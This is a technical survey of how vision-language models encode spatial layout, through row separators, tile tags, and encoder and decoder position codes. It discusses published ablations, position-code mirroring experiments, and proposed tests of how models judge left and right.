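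A standard vision transformer with one-dimensional position vectors solved about 18% of test cases across 400 puzzles. Many of its outputs had the wrong size. In one example, it produced 19 tokens for a grid of 20 cells. Li and colleagues point out that such a sequence doesn't determine each cell's row and column.

They then padded every grid to a fixed maximum size before flattening it, replaced the one-dimensional position vectors with two-dimensional ones, and added "border tokens". These are a newline token after each row and end-of-grid tokens where the real grid stops and the padding starts. A later version added two-dimensional relative position codes, which adjust each attention score according to the distance between two cells. It also added codes for objects and a learned weighting of position against content. The results below are for a random sample of 100 puzzles.

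| Model | Border tokens | Two-dimensional position codes | Test cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | no | none | 15.98% |
| First version without border tokens | no | absolute | 62.71% |
| First version | yes | absolute | 67.30% |
| Full version without relative codes | yes | absolute | 60.78% |
| Full version | yes | absolute and relative | 78.77% |

Border tokens account for 4.59 points and relative position codes for 17.99, but each comparison starts from a different model, so these figures don't show that position codes are four times as useful as separators. The object codes in the full version also take up space that the first version used for row and column codes. Li and colleagues say this is why removing the relative codes lowers the result below the first version's.

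Li and colleagues pad every grid to the same size, so the newline tokens always fall at the same places in the sequence and carry no information about the width of the real grid. The end-of-grid tokens do provide that information, so the 4.59 points could come entirely from them. All the models with border tokens also have two-dimensional position codes, so none of them has to compute columns from the newlines. The missing test is to train a model with one-dimensional positions on grids of varying width, with and without a newline after each row. This would show whether a transformer can learn the separator algorithm when it has no easier source of layout.

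Li and colleagues also cite evidence that flattening a grid into a sequence favours one direction. Language models that read ARC grids row by row do much worse when a puzzle about horizontal movement is rotated by 90 degrees. Separators could let a decoder compute which tokens are vertical neighbours, but those tokens still wouldn't be next to each other in the sequence.

### Generators that write their own separators

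An image generator that had to write both patches and separators one token at a time would allow a more direct measurement. To end each row after W patches, it would have to track the column, just as Claude tracks the character count. A separator even one patch early or late is a clear error, so an experimenter could count errors without asking the model questions. The requested width would have to vary, because a model that always draws one width can learn fixed positions for its separators.

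Intern Lumina U2 can't provide this measurement because it doesn't generate its own row delimiters. The ARC models must generate their own newlines, and Li and colleagues count an answer as solved only if every token is correct, including border tokens. But they don't report newline errors separately, and because the newlines are at fixed positions, such errors would reveal little about column tracking.

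A low error rate would show that a model can count columns while generating an image, but not that it uses this count when answering questions about an image.

### Has anyone tested separators in a trained model?

No one appears to have published a test of how deleting, moving, replacing or masking a trained vision-language model's row separators affects its answers about layout, though such a test could easily be in the appendix of a paper on another subject. Retraining a model without separators is a different experiment, because the new model can learn to get layout from other sources.

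The choice of models explains part of the gap. Cui and colleagues edited position codes in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and Liu and colleagues replaced visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, but none of these models has row separators.

Research on token pruning comes close to testing this. Pruning methods discard most of the visual tokens to save computation, and in a model with separators they would have to either keep or drop the separators. Huang, Ma and colleagues (*NÜWA*, 2026) used LLaVA-1.5, which has no separators, but their results show how much damage changing the position ids can do. They pruned with VisionZip, which packs the position ids of the remaining tokens close together. With 128 of the 576 tokens, the model's score on RefCOCO, a test of locating a described object, fell from 58.30 to 4.49. When they spread the ids of the same 128 tokens over the original range,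 the score rose to 21.39. Spreading the ids lowered the score on VQAv2, a general question-answering test, by 1.3 points.

Deleting separators also closes up the position ids, though by far less. The change in ids alone could therefore cause some loss of accuracy in locating objects, which a general question-answering test could miss.

If a pruning method removed patches but kept every separator, a decoder could still find a remaining patch's row by counting the separators before it. But the distance to the latest separator would no longer give the patch's column, unless the remaining patches kept their original position ids.

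### Why deleting the separators is not enough

Deletion is the obvious experiment, but a drop in accuracy after it would have at least four possible explanations:

- **The decoder lost its source of layout.** This is the hypothesis under test.
- **The position ids shifted.** In a grid 24 patches wide, vertical neighbours are 25 places apart with separators and 24 apart without them. A decoder trained with separators has met a spacing of 24 only in images 23 patches wide.
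- **The input became unfamiliar.** A decoder that has seen a separator after every row of every image might perform worse without them even if it never used them for layout.
- **The separators had another function.** They might serve as attention sinks, tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing more useful to read. Without a sink, that attention would fall on patches and add noise. A separator can also attend to its whole row, so it might store a summary of what the row shows.

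Finding no change would also be ambiguous, because the decoder could rely on the encoder's position code instead. Cui and colleagues found a hint of a similar backup in models without separators. While the encoder's code was intact, mirroring the decoder's position ids and token order changed few answers about left and right. After they removed the encoder's width code, accuracy fell to near chance and few usable questions remained, but the same mirroring reversed close to 30% of the answers to those questions.

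### A design that separates the explanations

The effect of the position ids is the easiest to isolate. In one condition, an experimenter deletes the separators but keeps every other token's original id, so one id is skipped at the end of each row. In a second condition, the separators stay, but the other tokens get the ids they would have had after deletion. If accuracy falls only in the second condition, the ids were responsible. However, the skipped ids in the first condition still mark the row boundaries, so a decoder that stays accurate there might be using them to find the rows.

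A less disruptive method is to leave the separators in place and block other tokens from attending to them, which keeps the input and the ids as they were in training. Blocking can also show where the information goes. Performance should drop when attention from the patches is blocked if they take their columns from the separators, or when attention from the question is blocked if its tokens use the separators directly. The blocking has to start in the first layer, because Claude's character count is already accurate after two layers. If patches copy their columns that early, blocking attention only in later layers would have no effect.

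Blocking attention to the separators still removes any attention sink and any stored summary of image content. To test for the summary, an experimenter can keep the separators' keys, so that heads still attend to them, and replace their value vectors with averages over many other images of the same shape. Averaging removes the content specific to one image but keeps the row number and the width. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the separators store image content.

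| Intervention | Position ids of other tokens | Attention sink | Row content in separators | Layout in separators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | shift | lost | lost | lost |
| Delete, keep old ids | unchanged | lost | lost | lost, but gaps remain |
| Block attention | unchanged | lost | lost | lost |
| Average the values | unchanged | kept | lost | kept |
| Move by half a row | shift by at most one | kept | mixed across two rows | changed in a known way |

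Moving the separators is the most informative of these tests, because it predicts a specific wrong answer. Take the grid with 4 rows of 6 and move every separator three places to the left:

```
Original:  0 1 2 3 4 5 |  6 7 8 9 10 11 |  12 13 ...
Moved:     0 1 2 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 |  9 10 11 12 13 14 |  15 16 ...
```

Moving the separators keeps the sequence the same length and shifts no patch by more than one place. Patches 7 and 10 are originally in the same row, in columns 1 and 4, counting from zero. After the move, patch 7 is the fifth patch after a separator and patch 10 is the second, so a decoder that measures distance from the latest separator would put them in columns 4 and 1. It should then reverse its answer about which object is on the left. If both objects are in the same half of the image, their columns shift together and the answer should stay the same, so these questions control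 for general disruption. The top row should be left out because its first three patches still take their columns from the start of the image.

The separator algorithm also predicts a vertical error. The moved separators put patch 10 one row below patch 7, although the two are level in the picture.

Other controls can come from existing work. The random-token control that Liu and colleagues used would show whether blocking 24 separators does more harm than blocking 24 ordinary patches. Questions about colour or object type would show whether the blocking also harms answers that don't depend on position. Asking the model to draw boxes as well would catch errors that a choice between "left" and "right" misses.

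The choice of model also matters. LLaVA-NeXT adds only one `image_newline` to a single-tile image, so a test of its row separators needs an image with several tiles, which also has tile borders. Pixtral doesn't tile its images, but its encoder has a two-dimensional position code. The experimenter would have to run each test twice, once with that code intact and once with it scrambled. If moving the separators reverses answers only when the code is scrambled, the decoder can compute columns from them but normally relies on the encoder. Fuyu-8B has no encoder and therefore no such code, which makes it the simplest model to start with if it answers enough spatial questions correctly before any edits.

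## Do models trained with markers perform better?

Most published comparisons find that models trained with markers perform better, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to about seven points on questions about documents. Developers usually measure it with a training ablation, in which they train the same model with and without a component and compare benchmark scores. The main ablations of row separators and tile tags date from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures describe models of that time. Researchers have since tended to study other questions. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), for example, compares tiling with encoding the whole image at its native resolution.

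### Row separators and the variety of image shapes

Dong and colleagues trained InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD with and without its newline token at two limits on image size. The smaller limit, HD-9, allowed at most 9 tiles and 1,561 visual tokens per image. The larger limit, 4KHD, allowed up to 55 tiles per image for document-reading tasks and 25 for other tasks, and the longest sequence was 8,737 tokens.

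| Benchmark | HD-9, no newline | HD-9, newline | 4KHD, no newline | 4KHD, newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 79.5 | 79.4 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 50.3 | 50.5 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 74.0 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 78.2 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 79.1 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| SEED-Bench, part (general questions) | 75.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.2 |

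With up to 9 tiles, the newline changed the four text-reading scores by at most 0.2 points. Under the larger tile limit, it raised all four by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The general scores barely changed in either setting. The SEED-Bench figures come from 2,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about one point, so the gain of 0.7 and the loss of 0.2 could both be noise.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to handle a limited range of image shapes without markers. Raising the limit from 9 tiles to 55 increases the number of possible grids from 23 to 231. A row of the reassembled grid has 12 to 108 visual tokens with the 9-tile limit and up to 660 with the 55-tile limit. LLaVA-1.5 has the narrowest possible range, since all its rows are the same length.

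However, the two settings also differ in sequence length, and a decoder might need separators more in a long sequence even if every image had the same shape. Training with 55 tiles in one fixed grid, with and without newlines, would show which factor matters.

The design in *Molmo2* (2026) follows the same reasoning as that of Dong and colleagues. It adds "column tokens" to indicate the aspect ratio of an image with several crops, but omits them for an image with a single crop because that crop is always square. This design choice doesn't show how much the tokens help.

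The newline also has a fairly small effect compared with the thumbnail. When Dong and colleagues removed the thumbnail from the HD-9 model, MMBench fell by 4.4 points and InfoVQA by 2.6, which is more than the newline changed any score in the table.

### Tile tags in NVLM

Dai and colleagues found larger gains from tile tags. They tested NVLM-D, the NVLM model that puts visual tokens in the decoder's main sequence, with a 34-billion-parameter decoder and up to six tiles per image. They trained each version for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 128 and scored the final checkpoint rather than picking the best one.

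| Benchmark | One low-resolution view | Tiles, no tag | Grid tag | Bounding-box tag | Numbered tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 52.9 | 80.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| OCRBench (text reading, out of 1,000) | 622 | 728 | 787 | 791 | 806 |
| ChartQA | 64.8 | 76.1 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 67.0 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| TextVQA | 78.2 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
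| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 46.1 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 50.9 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 52.0 |

The numbered tag added 7.2 points on DocVQA and 78 on OCRBench. Most of the improvement over a single low-resolution view came from the tiles themselves, which raised DocVQA by 27.3 points without tags. On MMMU, however, tiles without tags scored slightly lower than the single view, and adding the numbered tag raised the score above it.

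The same comparison with NVLM-X, which reads the image through cross-attention, used 10,000 training steps of 512 examples each. The numbered tag raised DocVQA from 75.4 to 80.9, OCRBench from 682 to 744, ChartQA from 73.2 to 79.2 and TextVQA from 75.2 to 78.6. The other three scores rose by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

NVLM-D and NVLM-X can't use the tile tag in the same way. In NVLM-D the tag comes before its tile, so the causal mask prevents the tag from attending to the tile, but the tile's tokens can attend to the tag and copy its number. In NVLM-X the tag attends to its own tile and can collect information from it, which later text tokens can then get by attending to the tag. The tags add five to seven points on DocVQA in both models, so we can't tell from the size of the gain which mechanism produced it.

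### Why did the numbered tag win?

The numbered tag performed best although it gives less layout information than the other two. Dai and colleagues hypothesise that it generalises better at test time, which is plausible because the grid scheme leaves some tags with much less training. With up to six tiles, the numbered scheme needs six tags and the grid scheme needs 14, plus one each for the thumbnail. The sixth numbered tag appears in four different grids, but the tag for the sixth column appears only when an image is six tiles wide and one high.

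If this is the reason, the numbered tag's advantage should be largest on images with rare grids. Dai and colleagues report only one score per benchmark, so we can't check this from their table.

The table shows that the choice of format accounts for a small part of the gain. The grid and bounding-box tags each account for 6.5 of the 7.2 points gained on DocVQA, and for 59 and 63 of the 78 points on OCRBench. On ChartQA, the grid tag matches the numbered tag. All three formats mark where each tile starts and give it its own label. Most of the improvement might come from simple segmentation, which lets the decoder separate one tile from the next.

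The difference between formats could also be partly chance. On OCRBench the numbered tag leads the grid tag by 19 questions, and the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 13. That choice probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the numbered tag is best or joint best on all seven benchmarks. But each format appears to have been trained only once, and a good training run can raise all seven scores.

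Results from two other models make segmentation more plausible. One is LLaVA-UHD, which puts commas and newlines between tiles. Removing them lowered scores on all six benchmarks that Xu and colleagues tested, and they conclude that the decoder needs these markers to learn how the tiles fit together. Their operation counts suggest a different reading, because the real baseline is almost certainly a variant that cuts every image into 2 × 2 tiles and skips the compression layer. For an image of the maximum size, that variant needs 80.10 trillion operations and the version without markers needs 80.07 trillion, while the full LLaVA-UHD needs 14.63 trillion.

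Compared with this baseline, the VQAv2 score fell from 81.2 to 79.3 and the other scores fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The tiles had the same arrangement in every image, so the commas and newlines couldn't add any information about that arrangement, though they could still mark the borders between tiles.

The other result is for inputs with several separate images. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 59.91% to 53.46% without the delimiter tokens, which separate the images but give no position. Replacing them with other special tokens brought accuracy to only 53.92%, so the model depended on the specific tokens it was trained with, rather than on having any token at the border. The tokens appear to have been removed or replaced after training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input.

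Two extra training runs would test the segmentation explanation for NVLM. In one, every tile would get the same tag. In the other, the tiles would get the usual numbers, but in a random order for each image.

| Tag | Marks the border | Distinguishes the tiles | Gives their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Same tag on every tile | yes | no | no |
| Numbers in random order | yes | yes | no |
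| Usual numbers | yes | yes | yes |

If identical tags brought the DocVQA score close to 87.4, segmentation would be enough to explain the gain. If only numbered tags did, the decoder would need the tags to determine the order of the tiles, even though the tiles already enter the sequence in that order.

### A test with little effect

In *MM1.5*, a report on a family of Apple models, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that markers between tiles are "not strictly necessary". They trained three versions of a three-billion-parameter model on images cut into exactly four tiles, with a thumbnail in front. The first version had no markers. The second had text separators, with a comma between columns, another marker between rows and a colon for the thumbnail. The third had an index giving each tile's image number, row and column.

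| Markers | DocVQA | InfoVQA | Text-reading average | Referring and grounding average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 48.3 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 62.5 |
| Separators | 74.3 | 49.7 | 58.8 | 74.5 | 62.5 |
| Index | 73.4 | 48.6 | 58.6 | 74.8 | 62.4 |

Separators raised scores by 1.1 points on DocVQA and 1.4 on InfoVQA, far less than the gain in NVLM. Moving the thumbnail after the tiles, without any markers, also raised InfoVQA by 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the causal mask then lets the thumbnail's tokens attend to all the tiles.

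The index did best on referring and grounding, tasks in which the model has to interpret or write coordinates. An explicit address ought to help most in these tasks, and Zhang and colleagues expected it to. But the index beat the separators by only 0.3 points on them, and it scored lower than the separators on both document tests. Despite these small effects, Zhang and colleagues used the index in the final model, which they trained with up to nine tiles.

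One likely reason markers mattered so much more in NVLM is that the MM1.5 test had little for them to clarify. Four tiles can form only three grids, and each tile gives 144 tokens, so every border falls at the same place in the token sequence for every image. The decoder could learn those places during training. In NVLM, the number of tiles varies from one to six. This explanation would fit Dong and colleagues' finding that a narrow range of layouts made row separators almost useless. The two models also differ in other ways that could matter. NVLM's decoder is about ten times larger, and its vision encoder stays frozen, while MM1.5 trains its encoder along with everything else.

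### Learned tokens and text strings

Marafioti and colleagues compared two ways of marking each tile's row and column in SmolVLM. With text strings, training hit early plateaus that they call the "OCR loss plague", in which the training loss dropped suddenly but the model got no better at reading text. Replacing each string with one learned token reduced these plateaus and raised scores on image and video benchmarks. The small models benefited most, and strings worked fairly well for the larger ones.

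Since both versions of SmolVLM's markers give the same tile positions, the improvement can't come from extra layout information. The better-scoring markers clearly helped by making training easier. The comparison didn't include a version without markers, so it doesn't show how much SmolVLM gains from having them.

A larger model gave a different result. *mPLUG-DocOwl 1.5* (2024) describes a document-reading model with a seven-billion-parameter decoder and up to nine tiles. When its developers replaced learned position embeddings with text tags, the DocVQA score rose from 78.9 to 79.8 and ChartQA from 68.1 to 69.1, while TabFact, a test of statements about tables, fell from 78.1 to 77.7. The differences are small but consistent with Marafioti and colleagues' remark that strings cause less trouble in larger models. Adding training tasks in which the model had to locate text on the page had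 a larger effect than changing the format, raising the three scores by 1.8, 1.4 and 2.7 points.

### Benchmarks that mix reading with layout

Most of the large gains are on documents, charts and other tests of reading. These gains could come from questions that don't depend on layout, even though documents and charts have a lot of it. To answer "what is the invoice number?", for example, the model has to find one phrase, which may lie entirely inside one tile. It does need layout to find the value in the third column of a table's second row. DocVQA and ChartQA each report one average over all their questions, so a higher score doesn't show which kind improved.

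Reading tests also depend heavily on detail that only the tiles provide, so anything that makes tiles easier to process should improve scores on them. NVLM's results on TextVQA fit this. In NVLM-D, tiles without tags raised the score by only 0.2 points, and the numbered tag added 1.5. In NVLM-X, tiles raised it by 12 points, and the tag added 3.4. The gain from the tag only loosely follows the gain from tiles, since NVLM-D's AI2D score rose 12.9 points with tiles and only 2.2 more with the tag.

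Token order also affects reading scores without markers. *AnchorPrune* (2026) reports a test in which a model received the same 64 visual tokens in two orders. Restoring the original row-by-row order raised OCRBench from 26.9% to 28.9% and TextVQA from 55.5% to 56.1%. A tile tag could similarly improve OCRBench by helping the decoder follow the reading order from tile to tile, even if the tag gave it no coordinates.

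Conversely, a general benchmark can miss a severe loss of layout. Zhang and colleagues tested a model trained only with four tiles on images split into up to nine. The referring and grounding average stayed at 74.0 as long as every image had at least four tiles. When they let small images have fewer, it fell to 24.5, which they attribute to the conversion from coordinates within a tile to coordinates in the whole image. The average on general questions fell only from 63.8 to 62.6. The DocVQA score didn't fall, though this is weaker evidence because document pages are often large enough to need four or more tiles.

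Referring and grounding scores are therefore a better test of whether markers affect how models handle layout. Among these ablations, only the MM1.5 test includes them, and its largest gain from markers is 0.8 points.

### What a comparison of two trained models can show

A developer deciding whether to include tile tags can rely on the NVLM result. The version with tags scored higher, and the few added tokens require little extra computation. The result is much weaker evidence about how the decoder locates parts of an image.

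The comparison is difficult partly because the two models have different weights. Markers may have made it easier to learn which visual tokens belong together during training, but have little effect afterward. Testing the model trained with markers without them would measure how much it still depends on them.

*S-Mind* (2026) reports this kind of test for another type of spatial token, in a model that reasons about scenes seen from several viewpoints. Withholding the tokens from the trained model, with its weights unchanged, lowered its average score over four benchmarks by 2.87 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 2.37 after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Even without the tokens, the final model beat every baseline built on the same base model. So the tokens helped the model answer, but much of its advantage remained without them. None of the marker ablations reports the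 same check, and it's quite possible that much of NVLM's seven-point gain would also remain if the tags were withheld from the trained model.

A training ablation that finds no gain is just as hard to interpret. In the HD-9 test, the model with newlines may have used them to find its rows, while the model without them may have learned to get the same information from token positions or the encoder. The two models would then score the same even though they worked differently. Models can evidently learn such substitutes to some degree. InternVL3 has no tile tags, yet Cui and colleagues found that swapping two side-by-side tiles lowered the left-right accuracy of its 2B version from 66.7% to 63.0%. Its decoder therefore gets at least some layout information from the order of the tiles.

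## In models without row separators, where do answers about left and right come from?

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 insert no row separators, yet the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL answers about 90% of left-right questions correctly on CV-Bench, a common test of spatial skills. Researchers have tested other possible sources of layout, such as the encoder position code and the decoder position ids, by editing them one at a time in trained models. The evidence suggests that answers about left and right come mainly from the encoder. The evidence is more mixed when the model has to give coordinates.

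### Removing position codes one axis at a time

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, disabled the position codes of the encoder and the decoder separately. One of their edits sets every position number on an axis to zero, so that all patches appear to be in the same column or row. Another shuffles the numbers. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs from What'sUp, a benchmark in which one object is left of, right of, on or under another.

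| Edit | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 83.5% |
| Encoder: all columns set to zero | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| Encoder: all rows set to zero | 46.6% | 78.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Decoder: x ids set to zero | 68.9% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 85.4% |
| Decoder: all three ids set to zero | 73.8% | 93.2% | 99.0% | 87.4% |

The decoder rows almost certainly describe edits to the visual tokens alone. A caption in the paper says the edits affect only text tokens, but the discussion describes edits to visual tokens. Giving every word of the question the same position should also have ruined the answers. When Zhang and colleagues set all three ids to zero for text and visual tokens together, accuracy fell to 0%.

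Without the encoder's columns, the model almost never got "left" or "right" correct. Guessing evenly among four options would give 25%, so the model must have switched to other answers. Removing the encoder's rows mainly hurt "on" and "under". Removing the decoder's ids did no comparable damage, and accuracy on "left" rose by 25 points or more, which the paper does not explain.

LLaVA-OneVision, which has learned position vectors in its encoder and one running position number in its decoder, gave a similar result on What'sUp. Shuffling the encoder's position vectors lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 12.3%, while shuffling the decoder's position ids lowered it only to 97.7%. On COCO-QA, which asks about everyday photographs, the decoder shuffle had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 86.6% to 72.5%, though the encoder shuffle lowered it much further, to 23.9%. The decoder's ids therefore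 matter for some spatial questions in this model.

The balance can differ in models that process images mostly inside the language model. In Mono-InternVL, a small model of this kind, shuffling the decoder's ids lowered What'sUp accuracy from 37.5% to 9.5%, while shuffling the visual part's code lowered it to 22.5%. On COCO-QA, the two edits lowered scores about equally. The scores were low before either edit, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the Qwen2.5-VL results apply to a model such as Fuyu, which has no encoder.

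These edits show that Qwen2.5-VL needs its encoder's position code, but not that the code tells it which side an object is on.

### Mirroring one signal and leaving the pixels alone

Cui and colleagues predicted more specifically that if a model gets left and right from the encoder's column numbers, reversing those numbers should make it answer as if the photograph were flipped. They describe Zhang and colleagues' study as the closest earlier work, but note that it did not compare each changed answer with the answer for a flipped image.

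A real horizontal flip changes several things at once. The patches move to new columns, the pixels inside each patch face the other way, and the visual tokens reach the decoder in a different order. Cui and colleagues keep the pixels fixed and reverse one position signal. Suppose an image is six patches wide, with a cup in column 1 and a plate in column 4:

```
content:              .   cup    .    .  plate   .
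original columns:     0     1    2    3    4     5
mirrored columns:     5     4    3    2    1     0
half-grid shift:      3     4    5    0    1     2
```

In the original, the plate is three columns to the right of the cup. With mirrored columns, the encoder computes attention as if the plate were three columns to the left. (The last line is a control, explained below.)

This change has to reach the decoder through the visual tokens. In InternVL3, each patch's vector includes a learned position vector from the start. *Reading Images Like Texts* argues that with rotary embedding, which Qwen2.5-VL uses, position can appear only through interactions between patches. The offset between the cup and the plate affects how much their patches attend to each other, and so affects the encoder's output vectors.

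This edit predictably has some effect, because an encoder treats a patch nearly the same way wherever it lies, apart from its position code. Mirroring the code is therefore close to moving every patch to the opposite column. The experiment measures how much of the answer changes when the pixels inside the patches and the order of the tokens stay the same.

Cui and colleagues tested the decoder with two separate edits. The first mirrors the width ids and leaves the tokens in place. The second moves the tokens to mirrored places in the sequence but keeps each token's id, so only the causal order changes. They ran InternVL3 with a single tile for these tests.

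### Results for left and right

CV-Bench has 383 left-right questions with two options each. Cui and colleagues first counted how often the answer after an edit matched the answer for the truly flipped image. They then looked only at questions the model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image. This excludes cases where the model outputs "left" regardless of the image.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
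|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions: same answer as for the flipped image** | | | |
| No edit | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Encoder columns mirrored | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| **Questions correct in both orientations: answer changes** | | | |
| Encoder columns mirrored | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Decoder width ids mirrored | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Mirroring the encoder's columns had much less effect on answers about up and down, changing 3.1% to 7.8% of them in the same three models. The edit therefore did not simply make the models unreliable on every question.

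Cui and colleagues also ran the reverse test, flipping the pixels and reversing the column numbers in both the encoder and the decoder. This mirrored the patch contents and the token order, but the position numbers still matched the original scene. The answer differed from the flipped-image answer on 84.1% of questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.4% in Qwen3-VL-4B. The answers mostly followed the position numbers, even though every object faced the other way.

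In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of the effect comes from four of the encoder's 32 layers, the only ones that allow attention across the whole image. The other 28 allow attention only within small windows. Mirroring the columns in the four layers alone changed 95.4% of the answers, the same share as mirroring them in every layer. Mirroring them in the 28 windowed layers changed only 6.7%, which is unsurprising because a windowed layer can't compare two objects in different windows. Mirroring them in the last layer alone changed 72.5%, a larger effect than Cui and colleagues expected. Since rotary embedding acts again in every layer, these results don't show where the encoder first represents left and right.

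### Does the answer reverse, or does the edit only disrupt it?

When the only options are "left" and "right", damaging a model's position code can produce the same answers as mirroring it. After the encoder edit, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched the flipped-image answer on 87.5% of questions, but it was already biased toward "left". The edit changed all of its correct "right" answers but only 62.2% of its correct "left" answers, so part of the effect came from the model defaulting to "left".

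One of Cui and colleagues' control scrambles shifts the column numbers by half the width of the grid, as in the last line of the diagram above. It changed 77.6% to 84.0% of the left-right answers, nearly as many as the mirror did. This control is less neutral than it seems, because it swaps the two halves of the image. The cup moves to column 4 and the plate to column 1, so their order reverses, as it does under the mirror. Two objects in the same half keep their order.

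Random scrambles give a cleaner comparison because some reverse the order of the two objects and others keep it. In Qwen3-VL-4B, scrambles that kept the order changed 16.6% of the answers, and those that reversed it changed 28 percentage points more. The corresponding figures were 31.2% and 31 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 43.5% and 26 points for InternVL3-2B. The order of the objects clearly matters, but disruption alone also changes many answers, especially in InternVL3-2B.

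What'sUp allows a stricter test because it offers four options. A model that has lost position information could switch from "left" to "on" or "under", while one with left and right swapped should switch to "right". Mirroring the encoder's columns moved 72.1% of the left-right answers to the opposite side in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 90.6% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 94.9% in InternVL3-2B. When random scrambles changed answers in the Qwen models, mostly fewer than a third moved to the opposite side, where chance would give a third. The half-grid shift again had much the same effect as the mirror.

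The mirror also reduced accuracy on other tasks. The Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy at reading a single printed word fell to zero, though about a third of their readings began with the word's last letters in reverse order. Counting accuracy fell by 15.6 points in the 3B version and 18.3 points in the 7B version, while a real flip left it unchanged.

### Relative order or the half of the image?

A model can answer "is the cup left of the plate?" by comparing the positions of the two objects. It can also use only the cup's position and answer "left" if the cup is in the left half of the image, which is often correct. A mirrored code would reverse the answers from both methods.

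InternVL3-2B may use the second method, going by the half of the image an object is in, at least some of the time. The half-grid shift changed 82.6% of its answers when it reversed the order of the objects, and 96.8% when it kept the order. The shift moves every object to the other half, so a model using this method would change its answer in both cases. If the model compared the objects instead, its answers should have changed more often when the order was reversed.

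The models' mistakes are also consistent with this. When Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in a question, which reversed the correct answer, 64% to 93% of the wrong answers stayed the same. A model that ignores the second object in the question would repeat its answer if both objects were on the same side of the image. But so would a model that always prefers "left" or one that confuses the two objects, so the swap doesn't identify the cause.

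Encoders appear to provide both the order of objects and their absolute coordinates. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by editing the encoder's vectors for coloured squares. The edit should change the answer from blue to red if the vectors encode the squares' order, or to green if they encode absolute coordinates. Both red and green appeared in substantial numbers.

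Even with a good position code, the decoder must connect the right objects to the right relation to answer correctly. SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained further on spatial tasks, scored 84.1% on CV-Bench's relation questions, against 76.1% for the original model. Cui and colleagues combined the original encoder with SpatialLadder's decoder and got 85.3%. SpatialLadder's encoder with the original decoder scored 72.0%, so the improvement came from the decoder, at least in this model. This second combination may have scored below the original model because its encoder and decoder had not been trained together.

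### Why the decoder result is weaker in Qwen2.5-VL

Mirroring the decoder's width ids changed almost no answers in Qwen2.5-VL, but the edit hardly altered the decoder's computation. The slow rotary pairs that encode width turn by at most 0.000178 radians per column. In an image 36 visual tokens wide, mirroring changes an offset by at most 35 columns, which alters an angle by only 35 × 0.000178 ≈ 0.0062 radians, or about a third of a degree. The decoder could hardly have used these ids to tell left from right, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence about decoder ids in general.

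InternVL3-2B is a better test. Its decoder uses a single running position id for all its rotary pairs. Mirroring the ids within each row changed the rotary angles by 0.32 radians on average, but only 2.5% of the left-right answers changed.

Token order also had little effect. Mirroring it changed 0.3% of the answers in Qwen3-VL-4B and 2.0% in InternVL3-2B, counting only questions answered correctly in both orientations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring changed 2.9% of all left-right answers. Reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right, changed 4.4%, so the few changes from mirroring are probably due to general disruption. The decoder-side result also held when InternVL3-2B ran with its usual tiles and thumbnail.

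These tests left the encoder's width code intact, so they could miss a backup in the decoder. When Cui and colleagues removed that code, accuracy fell to about chance, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 47 questions correctly in both orientations, and InternVL3-2B answered 44. The table shows how many of those answers changed after the decoder edits.

| Decoder edit, with the encoder's width code removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B |
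|---|---|---|
| Width ids mirrored | 6.4% | 20.5% |
| Token order mirrored | 25.5% | 29.5% |
| Both mirrored | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Token order now changed more answers than before, and the ids mattered in InternVL3-2B, where the edit changes the angles substantially. The decoder may therefore keep a weak backup. But the samples are small (the 95% interval for the 29.8% figure is 18.7% to 44.0%), and answers from a model near chance may change under almost any disturbance. Randomly scrambling the token order on the same questions would help distinguish a backup from noise.

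*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models*, another version of the work with the coloured squares, also describes two sources of layout. The dominant source is the encoder. The decoder's middle layers also represent spatial relations on the objects' tokens, but these representations have only a secondary influence on the answer.

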